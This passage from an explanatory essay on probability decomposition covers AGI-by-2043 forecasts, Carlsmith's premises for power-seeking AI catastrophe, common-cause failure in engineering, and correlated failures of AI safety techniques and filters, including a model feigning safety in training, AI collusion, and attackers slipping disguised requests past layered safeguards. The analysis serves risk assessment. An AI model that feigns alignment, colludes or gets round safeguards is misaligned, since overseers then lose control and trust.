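Christiano answered that conditional probabilities don't help with this kind of mistake. In his example, the five variables are independent, so the probability that X₂ is above zero, given that X₁ is, is still 1/2, and the product of the five conditional probabilities is still 1/32. That is the correct probability that all five are above zero, but the question was about their sum.

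The same point applies to any list of steps, because an outcome's probability has two parts:

P(outcome) = P(outcome and every step true) + P(outcome and at least one step false)

The chain rule gives the probability that every step is true. If the steps together guarantee the outcome, this equals the probability that every step is true and the outcome occurs. The outcome might also occur when at least one step is false. The probability of that is zero only if all the steps are required, and estimating the conditional probabilities carefully does not show whether they all are.

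The two men also argued about the derailments. Christiano asked whether a war over Taiwan would make AGI impossible. Sanders said that of course it wouldn't. He explained that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay transformative AI beyond 2043, and that he expected most wars not to. Christiano still didn't understand what event had a probability of 70%. The figure looked to him like the factor by which a forecaster lowers a forecast after considering war. On that reading, war is a reason to expect a later date, and he thought a forecaster who lists such reasons should also list reasons to expect an earlier one.

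Sanders is right on the narrow point that if a derailment means a delay past 2043, avoiding one is required by definition. But Christiano is right that the list is lopsided. Another critic showed how much this matters by adding three events that could put a late project back on schedule: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs from an early and expensive AGI, and an investment boom. He gave each a 5% chance. The probability of at least one is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, which raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the forecast rises to about 3%. The critic admitted that rescuing a project that is decades late is harder than derailing one that is barely on time, so 5% may be generous. One of the forecasters agreed that they had not given such events an explicit probability and said it was very reasonable to include them.

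Christiano also noticed that the forecasters had used the slow progress of self-driving cars to justify low probabilities for several steps. If cars can't yet drive themselves because the algorithms are poor, this is weak evidence that learning speed is a separate obstacle. Suppose a forecaster starts with 80% for each of three steps, for a product of 51%. A disappointing result would justify lowering one of them to 50%, which reduces the product to 32%. If the forecaster lowers all three to 50% because of the same result, the product falls to 13%.

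Both men thought they disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI takes over much of the research, algorithms, chips and robots could all improve together. In a comment under the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of the forecasters answered a similar argument by saying that an AI can't help build the chips needed to train it. Its less capable predecessors can, however, and the forecasters said they had allowed for that. Choosing different steps wouldn't settle how much those predecessors will help, but a better list would have let readers see how much depended on it.

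### Six premises for a catastrophe

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he estimates the probability of each one assuming that the earlier premises are true.

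| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
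| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in his note which premises had changed, but raising the two 40% figures to 57% would double the product.

The outcome is unlikely without premises 4 to 6. AI systems could hardly take power from all of humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage on the way, and premises 5 and 6 describe the outcome itself. Premises 2 and 3 are less essential. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, and a company might accidentally deploy one that didn't look attractive to deploy. Even premise 1 is not strictly required, since a system that lacks one of the listed abilities might still seek power.

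Carlsmith gives these examples and calls his estimate a lower bound because of them. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the premises. In a later exchange with critics, he guessed that the omitted routes made up no more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, so a list of premises can leave out much of the risk even when its author has thought hard about the gaps.

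As a check, Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises: the systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the unsafe ones cause the catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%. The three-premise version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every catastrophe that the six-premise version does and some others. Its probability should be at least as high, but it is half a percentage point lower. This gap is too small to matter with such rough numbers, though a large one would have proved that he had made a mistake in one of the versions. Carlsmith found the comparison only somewhat helpful because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

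### Steps to safety

Nate Soares of MIRI thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the report clear and well reasoned but disagreed with it on several points. One was that Carlsmith's model has a catastrophe happen only if six things all go wrong, whereas Soares thought that survival needs many things to go right and that failing at any one of them could be fatal. The forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses these two positions to illustrate the difference between conjunctive models, in which a disaster needs several conditions at once, and disjunctive models, in which any one of several conditions is enough.

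*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related concern that a list of steps towards catastrophe leads people to ask how humanity might avoid each one, when they should ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this lowers their estimates of the risk.

The effect could be large. Suppose a forecaster lists three things that must go wrong for a catastrophe and gives each 70%. The chance of catastrophe is then 34%. The next day, the forecaster lists three things that must go right for lasting safety, such as finding a method for building safe AI, persuading every leading developer to use it, and making sure that nobody abandons it later. At 70% each, the chance of safety is 34%, which leaves 66% for everything else. Both answers could be right, because the world could reach 2070 with neither a catastrophe nor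 lasting safety. But the forecaster would have to believe that the chance of this in-between state is just over 30%, and may never have considered it.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about how hard it is to build safe AI and how well society would cope with failures, and the direction of the list explains less of the gap between their estimates. Soares used essentially the same three steps as Carlsmith's short version and still put his own estimate at more than 77%. He gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, where Carlsmith had given 65%, 35% and 20%. The choice of steps has the most influence on forecasters who don't know what to think about each one, and Soares had strong views.

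### Adding up alternatives

People who reject long chains can make the opposite mistake. If a disaster can happen by many routes, an analyst can make it look almost certain by listing enough of them and overestimating the probability of each a little. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or a 64% chance that at least one happens. If the true figure for each route is 1%, the chance is only 18%. The error is easy to miss because few people would object to 5% for a single route, just as few object to 50% for a step in a chain.

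Nor are alternative routes usually independent. Take five routes to a catastrophe, each with a probability of 20%:

- Adding them gives 100%. This would be correct only if no two routes could ever happen together.
- If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.
- If all five require AI systems that can copy themselves to outside computers, and the chance of such systems is 30%, then the chance of catastrophe can't exceed 30%.

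Each route has the same probability in all three cases. An analyst who counts routes should therefore first look for requirements that the routes share, and multiply by the probability of each shared requirement only once.

People seldom make this mistake with explicit numbers. More often, they say that things can go wrong in many ways and conclude that disaster is likely, without estimating how likely any of those ways is. This argument is harder to criticise than one that multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, because there is no list of estimates to check.

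Most real risks need both conjunctive and disjunctive reasoning. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes a disaster that happens if A and B are both true, or if C is. If A has a probability of 50%, B has a probability of 40% given A, and C has an independent probability of 10%, the probability of the disaster is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 28%. An engineer would draw this as a fault tree with an AND gate below an OR gate, which, unlike a plain chain of steps, can include C as a separate cause.

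### The case for dividing anyway

Dividing an outcome into steps can go wrong in many ways, but that doesn't show that estimating the outcome directly is better. Carlsmith says that a short argument or a single guess can hide how many conditions a claim depends on, and some outcomes do need many things to happen.

In drug development, a compound must pass four stages to reach patients, and on average only 6.7% do. Someone impressed by a promising compound might guess 30% if they didn't consider each stage. Dividing the outcome into these stages works because a company normally can't skip one or make up for a failed trial with an excellent earlier one. The steps in the AI forecast lacked this property, and that was a flaw in the forecast. Having ten steps would have been fine otherwise.

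A forecaster who defended Carlsmith's method made a similar point about geopolitics. He said people tend to overestimate the chance that a border clash will lead to a war, and that listing what must happen in between usually lowers their estimate. But he could not remember using more than four steps for such a question.

A direct estimate is also harder to criticize in detail. Christiano could identify the fault in the ten-step forecast because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had published all ten factors. If they had published only the 0.4%, he could have said little more than that it seemed too low.

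### Testing a division

Five checks catch most of these errors, and an analyst can do them all before estimating anything precisely.

1. **Define the outcome.** Robots are required for AI that does nearly all human work, but may be optional for AI that doubles the size of the economy. Sanders said that he would have given higher probabilities for looser definitions such as this one.
2. **Suppose that each step is false.** If the outcome could still happen, the step is optional. The analyst should widen it to include the alternatives or give them a branch of their own.
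3. **Look for trade-offs.** If a surplus in one step can make up for a shortfall in another, the analyst should estimate both as quantities and work out how often the combination is large enough.
4. **Look in both directions.** A list of things that could delay or prevent the outcome needs a matching list of things that could bring it about.
5. **Divide it again.** The analyst should try a shorter list, and a list of steps to the opposite outcome, and find out why the answers differ.

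Take a gang that wants to steal from a bank with the help of AI. An analyst lists four steps: the gang gets round a commercial AI model's safeguards (30%), the model writes working malicious software (40%), the gang uses the software to enter the bank's network (50%), and it moves money out before anyone notices (20%). The product is 1.2%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The gang could succeed even if the first step fails, by downloading a model that has no safeguards. If such a model has an independent 50% chance of being good enough, the gang's chance of finding a usable model is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. Its chance of getting working software from a model is then 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%. If the gang also has an independent 40% chance of buying working software from other criminals, its chance of getting it from at least one source is 1 − 0.74 × 0.60, or about 56%. This kind of theft still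 requires entering the network and moving the money, so the gang's overall chance of success is 0.56 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 5.6%.

The repaired model gives the gang a 5.6% chance of succeeding, nearly five times the original figure, but AI accounts for only part of that. Without AI, the gang would still have had a 40% chance of buying the software and a 4% chance of succeeding, so the uplift from AI is 1.6 percentage points. A bank deciding how much to spend on security needs the 5.6% figure. An AI developer deciding whether to strengthen its safeguards needs to know how much of the 1.6 points those safeguards could remove, which is only part of it because the gang can still download a model that lacks them.

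## Estimating each step given the earlier ones

A forecaster with a sound list of steps still has to estimate the probability of each one given the earlier ones. From the forecaster's point of view, two steps are dependent if one causes the other or if both depend on something the forecaster doesn't know. People often check only whether one step causes another, and treat the two as independent if it doesn't.

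### Five permits and one minister

Suppose that a company needs permits from five agencies to build a power station. It doesn't know whether the new energy minister favours the project, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. If the minister is in favour, each agency grants its permit with a probability of 0.9. If not, the probability is 0.3. The agencies decide separately, so no permit has any effect on another. (All of these numbers are invented.)

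Each permit, taken alone, has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Multiplying five of these gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The correct calculation multiplies within each of the two possible worlds and then averages:

P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 29.6%

The simple product is too low by a factor of almost four. The figure of 0.6 is right for any single permit, but it is wrong for the rest once the first arrives, because the company has learned something about the minister. A permit is three times as likely under a favourable minister, so each one granted triples the odds that the minister is in favour. Even odds become 3 to 1 after the first permit and 81 to 1 after the fourth.

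| Permit | Chance that the minister is in favour, given the earlier permits | Chance of this permit | Chance of all permits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| Second | 75% | 0.75 | 45% |
| Third | 90% | 0.84 | 38% |
| Fourth | 96% | 0.88 | 33% |
| Fifth | 99% | 0.89 | 29.6% |

The chance of the second permit, for example, is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The chain rule gives the right answer when the forecaster uses the values in the third column.

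The size of the error depends on the number of steps and on how much the two worlds differ. In every row of the next table, each step has an average probability of 0.6.

| Probability of each step in the two worlds | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 (independent) | 22% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 23% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 29% | 17% | 5.4% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 38% | 30% | 17% |

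The simple product is too low by a factor of 29 when there are ten steps and the worlds are very different, but a forecaster can ignore the error when there are three steps and the worlds are similar.

A forecaster may also have no idea how likely the steps are, and consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another success after *n* successes in a row is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). The conditional probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product over *n* steps is 1/(n + 1). For six steps that is 1 in 7, whereas Silver's six stages at 50% each gave Trump a 1 in 64 chance.

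Conditional probabilities can also fall along a chain. In drug development, the success rate falls from Phase I to Phase II because the second test is harder. Success at one step can also use up something the next step needs, such as time before a deadline. A forecaster who automatically raises the later probabilities will make unlikely outcomes look too probable, so the adjustment needs a reason, such as a named cause that several steps share.

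### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's account of the multiple-stage fallacy, which Kaufman quotes in order to answer it, has three parts:

1. Forecasters multiply probabilities that aren't conditional. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined Trump collecting delegates in the spring without first revising his opinion of a candidate who had won everything up to March. Even forecasters who know that they should condition on the earlier stages do not revise far enough, because an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one.
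2. They overlook other routes, so some of the steps they multiply aren't required. Yudkowsky thought this had played little part in Silver's error.
3. They give middling probabilities to whatever is on the list, and so do readers who supply their own numbers. A sceptic with a motive will be tempted to add stages.

Revising too little is the hardest of these errors to detect, because the forecaster appears to be following the rules. Suppose the company in the permit example conditions on the earlier permits but moves each estimate only halfway from 0.60 to the correct value. It will use 0.60, 0.68, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.75. These estimates rise with each permit, as they should, but their product is 16%, a little over half the true figure.

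Kaufman accepts that all of these errors can happen but denies that his cryonics estimate was a bad case of them. He tried to revise his estimates as he went along. For example, he gave a low probability to the risk that simulating his brain would cost too much, since a society that could scan frozen brains would probably have very cheap computers. He also considered repairing the body instead of simulating the brain, but put the chance of success below 0.1%. He admits that his first version had so many catch-all "other" steps that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure, and says he later corrected this. As for motive, he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

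Other defenders reply that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" is misleading, because the chain rule is true and using it can't be a fallacy. On this view, a critic who uses the name has not made an objection until they say which factor is too low and why, or which step is optional.

This is correct, and it is a useful rule for arguments about published forecasts, but it doesn't help a forecaster who can't estimate the conditional probabilities accurately. If people reliably underestimate them, their answers will reliably be too low, even though the equation is true. Forecasters may also be uncomfortable writing down the right numbers. If an outcome with a 90% probability is divided into 24 required steps, the typical step must have a probability of 99.6%, and few people would write such a number 24 times in a row.

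Both sides are too confident about whether people reliably underestimate these conditional probabilities, since nobody has collected the paired forecasts that could settle the question. One forum commenter tried to reason it out by supposing that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth. He multiplied these to get an 8% chance of a correct model. His argument against multiplying many estimates relies on multiplying six guesses of his own, and it ignores the possibility that an overestimate at one step cancels an underestimate at another.

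### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI put their own probabilities on its six premises. For each of the 15 pairs of premises, a forum writer checked whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one also tended to give a high probability to the other. Thirteen of the correlations were positive. If the sign of each had been an independent coin toss, the chance of two or fewer negatives would have been 0.4%.

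The correlations were not independent of one another, because the same reviewers supplied all the numbers, and the writer warned readers to put almost no trust in the result. The way the data were prepared is another reason for caution. Soares had used three probabilities instead of six, so the writer split each of two 95% figures into equal factors, about 97.5% for each of two premises and 98.3% for each of three. The writer also measured probabilities by their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which 60% is 0.4 and 97.5% is 3.7. Soares's figures are so far from the other reviewers' on this scale that they alone could make most of the correlations positive.

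Even a flawless version of this analysis would measure how the reviewers differ, not whether the events depend on one another. If, in the permit example, an optimist gives every permit 0.9, a pessimist gives every permit 0.3, and both are sure that the permits are independent, their estimates for different permits will be perfectly correlated even though neither reviewer has made a conditioning error. The optimist's probability that all the permits are granted is 59% and the pessimist's is 0.2%, and each is correct if that reviewer is right about the minister. Conversely, if all the reviewers gave identical numbers, an analyst would find no correlation between them, however strongly the events depended on one another.

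The correlation does matter to someone who trusts both reviewers equally and wants to combine their views, just as it matters to the company that doesn't know the minister's attitude. Averaging the two reviewers' estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 7.8%. Multiplying each reviewer's estimates and then averaging the two products gives 29.6%, which is the right answer for someone who thinks one reviewer is correct but can't tell which.

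The forum writer also suggested why the estimates might rise or fall together. A reviewer who expects sudden jumps in technology will find it more plausible both that safe AI is hard to build and that a failure would grow into a takeover. A reviewer who thinks commercial incentives usually outweigh caution will give higher probabilities to both the premise about incentives and the one about deployment. To estimate the later premise properly, the reviewer must imagine that the earlier one has come true and ask whether that should change the general belief behind both estimates. The writer thought forecasters should go further and give more weight to people who had expected the earlier steps, even without understanding their reasons. That is sensible if those people made real predictions, but a forecaster who is only imagining that the steps happened has no record of who predicted them.

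### Common-cause failure

Engineers meet the same problem with backup equipment, where one shared cause can disable several safeguards. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a badly written procedure for calibrating sensors. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several parts to that fault, such as the same technician, software or room. A better procedure addresses the root cause and makes each sensor more reliable. Having two technicians calibrate the sensors separately addresses the coupling factor and makes a double failure less likely, though each sensor may be no more reliable than before.

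If engineers know the shared cause, they add it to the fault tree as a separate event. For example, two pressure sensors on one pipe connection will both fail if solids plug the connection. For the remaining shared causes, which they can't list individually, engineers usually use the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that such a cause disables all the redundant components at once.

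Suppose that each of two identical safeguards fails with a probability *p* when the plant needs it. Then

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

The first term covers two separate failures, and the second covers one shared failure. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.009² = 0.000081 and the second is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Their sum is 0.00108, about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the failures were independent. Shared failures account for 93% of the sum.

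| System | Probability that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards, independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two safeguards, β = 10% | 1 in 925 |
| Three safeguards, β = 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two safeguards, β = 5% | 1 in 1,700 |

Adding a third identical safeguard reduces the risk by almost nothing, while halving the shared failures nearly halves it. The model understates the benefit of the third safeguard, since a real shared cause may disable two safeguards but not the third. Engineers have more complicated models for such cases.

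Some dependence remains even if β is zero. Plants test standby equipment at intervals, and a failed part goes unnoticed until the next test. If λ is the failure rate and τ the time between tests, each part is out of action for an average fraction λτ/2 of the time. If two parts were independent, both would be out of action for (λτ)²/4 of the time. The correct figure for two parts tested on the same day is (λτ)²/3, a third higher, because both are most likely to be out of action just before the test. The time since the last test acts like the minister's attitude in the permit example.

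The value of β should come from failure records, but there are seldom enough of them. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, therefore provides a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, staff training and diversity of design. The score determines β, which is between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, and between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that connect them. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores look arbitrary.

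To reduce the work, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) recommends first trying a presumably cautious β of 10% everywhere, then studying in detail only the groups of parts that matter to the total. It also warns that two safeguards of different design may contain identical parts, so buying from two manufacturers doesn't guarantee independence.

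Analysts at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, update these probabilities after finding a defect, much as the company should after its first permit. If inspectors find that poor work has weakened one pump, they raise the probability that it fails and the probability that identical pumps fail with it, since the same work may have affected them all.

### AI safeguards that share a weakness

AI developers often rely on "defence in depth", which means combining several imperfect safeguards in the hope that at least one will work. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the safeguards always failed together, that would rise to 10% of cases, so ten would protect no better than one.

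Real safeguards lie between these extremes, but closer to the bad one than you might expect. With a β of 10%, which engineers use as a cautious guess for hardware, all ten safeguards fail together in about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, so they protect no better than a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate.

Dung and Mai then compare seven ways of training AI systems to behave safely, and judge which of seven general conditions could defeat each one. The most widely used is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. They think five conditions could defeat it:

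- AI abilities grow far beyond people's ability to judge them.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be safe.
- Later training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
- Checking an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

One related technique replaces the human ratings with another model's ratings. Another uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai's table lists both as vulnerable to all five of these conditions, and also to collusion between AI systems. A company that added both to human feedback would have three safeguards, but any of the five conditions could still make all three fail. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, with representation engineering, which alters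 a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only weakness these two clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations.

They stress that the table records their judgement, not measurements. It also can't supply a β, because two techniques might both be vulnerable to a deceptive model but fail on different occasions, so that one could catch what the other missed.

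Researchers have measured whether different AI models make the same mistakes, which is a simpler question. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. Knight and Leveson found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In the 2026 study, AI coding agents built on 23 models wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screening test. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

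Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program, so voting gave no protection once two members had the same fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

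The problem also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. All 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors were independent, they would all fail on only about one question in a million, even if each model got 40% of its answers wrong. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though weak models in the vote must explain part of that gap.

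Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. If a developer cuts its monitors' failure rate from 10% to 5%, but the share of failures in common rises from 30% to 60%, the chance of a shared failure stays at 3%. These experiments used programming tasks and test questions, so they don't measure β for two monitors watching an AI agent. But they don't justify assuming that β is zero, or borrowing the 10% that suits valves.

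An attacker makes shared weaknesses even more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's safety training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 5% of disguised harmful requests. If the misses are independent, one disguise in 8,000 gets past all three. With a β of 20%, about one in 100 does. Someone who tries 100 disguises at random has about a 1% chance of success in the first case and nearly a two-in-three chance in the second. An attacker who finds a disguise that works can also reuse it.

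### The cost of modelling dependence

A ten-parameter model of AI risk has 45 pairwise correlations. Nobody has data for them, and asking experts to estimate them all would be exhausting. Jackson and colleagues add that modeling the dependence between parameters can require new parameters so uncertain that including the dependence is no longer useful. They see this as a reason to use models with few parameters.

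The number of estimates needed depends on what the analyst wants to know. Calculating the probability that ten steps all happen requires only ten numbers, provided each is conditional on the earlier steps. The 45 pairs of steps become a problem when the analyst is unsure of those numbers and wants to simulate how far they could all be wrong in the same direction. Describing every combination of successes and failures across the ten steps would require 1,023 probabilities.

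Naming a shared cause requires far fewer estimates. If one unknown condition, such as the minister's attitude, accounts for most of the dependence between steps, the analyst needs its probability and two probabilities for each step, or 21 numbers for ten steps. Like engineers, the analyst can then model the largest shared causes explicitly and make a rough allowance for the rest. The analyst may, however, name the wrong cause or miss one that matters as much.

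Separating the worlds is also more useful to the company than a single probability. Its 29.6% is the average of 59% under a favourable minister and 0.2% under an unfavourable one, and the company should rarely plan for something in between. It should try to find out what the minister thinks before spending more time on the five separate estimates.

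## Finding the numbers and stating their uncertainty

A published risk estimate, unlike a worked example, needs figures that critics can trace to a source. For AI risks, those figures can come from records of past incidents, tests of AI systems, or expert judgement. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed attempts to combine these sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

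### Six steps and nine models

The cyber models treat the yearly damage from one type of attack as a product of four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose that 200 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises these four factors by 25%, 40%, 20% and 10% respectively, the damage grows by a factor of 1.25 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 2.31, to about $116 million. Modest increases in each factor can therefore more than double the damage, which someone looking only at the success rate would not notice.

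The method has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities in its own example. It dropped the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid, and kept nine that past attacks or expected uplift made important.
2. **Build a model of each.** The team split the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. It left out a tactic if failing at it wouldn't stop the attack.
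3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. The figures came from police, government agencies, security companies and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years, and a specialist reviewed each model.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** The team used two benchmarks.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
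6. **Simulate the total.** A computer drew values for all the factors from the experts' ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times.

The team also tested its reviewing process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one model and sending the model to a specialist. He objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show whether he would have noticed a figure that was wrong by a third. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who see a finished model may also keep their own estimates close to its numbers.

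### From a benchmark score to a probability

In the fifth step, which is the most original, the team looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

The experts assumed that a gang had full access to an AI system, and that a particular task was the hardest the system could solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimated the gang's chance of succeeding at one step of the attack. An expert might answer 30% without AI, 32% with a system that can solve only an easy task, and 55% with one that can solve the hardest task. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had first tried the idea on a single factor in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through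 Expert Elicitation*.

The experts' answers form a lookup table. A developer with a new model can run the benchmark, find the hardest task the model solves and read off the probability without calling the experts together again. This matters because developers release new models faster than anyone can organise a panel.

The table assumes that an AI system which solves one task also solves all the easier ones, but real systems are less consistent. The best BountyBench result that the team could find in 2025 came from a system that had solved five tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. To fit this into the table, the team added up the ranks, which gives 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so the team treated the system as one that could solve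 tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The real system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks, so the experts were judging a hypothetical system with different abilities.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money. The phishing model therefore had to use an AI system's skill at breaking into software as a proxy for how convincingly it writes fraudulent emails.

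### Nine people and five personas

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make. To save some effort, the team skipped factors whose baseline probability was already at least 85%.

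The experts followed the IDEA procedure, a modified form of the Delphi method, in which panellists revise their estimates after seeing each other's. Each expert first worked alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), and afterwards estimated everything again. One risk model could take up to a month of part-time work.

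That was too expensive to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team had Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. The model answered in a single round, because further rounds hadn't improved the estimates, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

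The team also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those made by humans. The AI probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the correct value, so the total can be far too low even when the probabilities agree closely. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI panel's.

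The human experts weren't fully reliable either. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they know their colleagues disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another.

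### The estimated uplift

The table shows how the expected damage changed with the best AI systems of late 2025, compared with the baseline.

| Scenario | Attackers | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fake invoices | One amateur | Up, the largest increase |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Up |
| Stealing passwords for resale | One to three people | Up |
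| Flooding a website with traffic | About ten professionals | Up |
| Ransomware, small company | About ten professionals | Up |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten professionals | Down |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | State-level group | Up |
| Sabotage of a large power company | State-level group | Up |
| Espionage against an arms maker | A leading state's best unit | Down |

The estimated damage was higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios damage rose mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others mainly because it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

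The two decreases show why that warning is necessary. The simulated experts argued that present AI tools would get in the way of highly skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them, which is possible. But they also gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and that alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, the team used a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

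Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $100,000, with limits of $20,000 and $1.6 million. The mean is about $337,000. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $110,000, with limits of $60,000 and $200,000. The mean falls to about $117,000, even though the most likely damage has risen, because the new estimate mistakenly leaves out the rare, very expensive attacks.

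### What the 2025 scores say about 2026 systems

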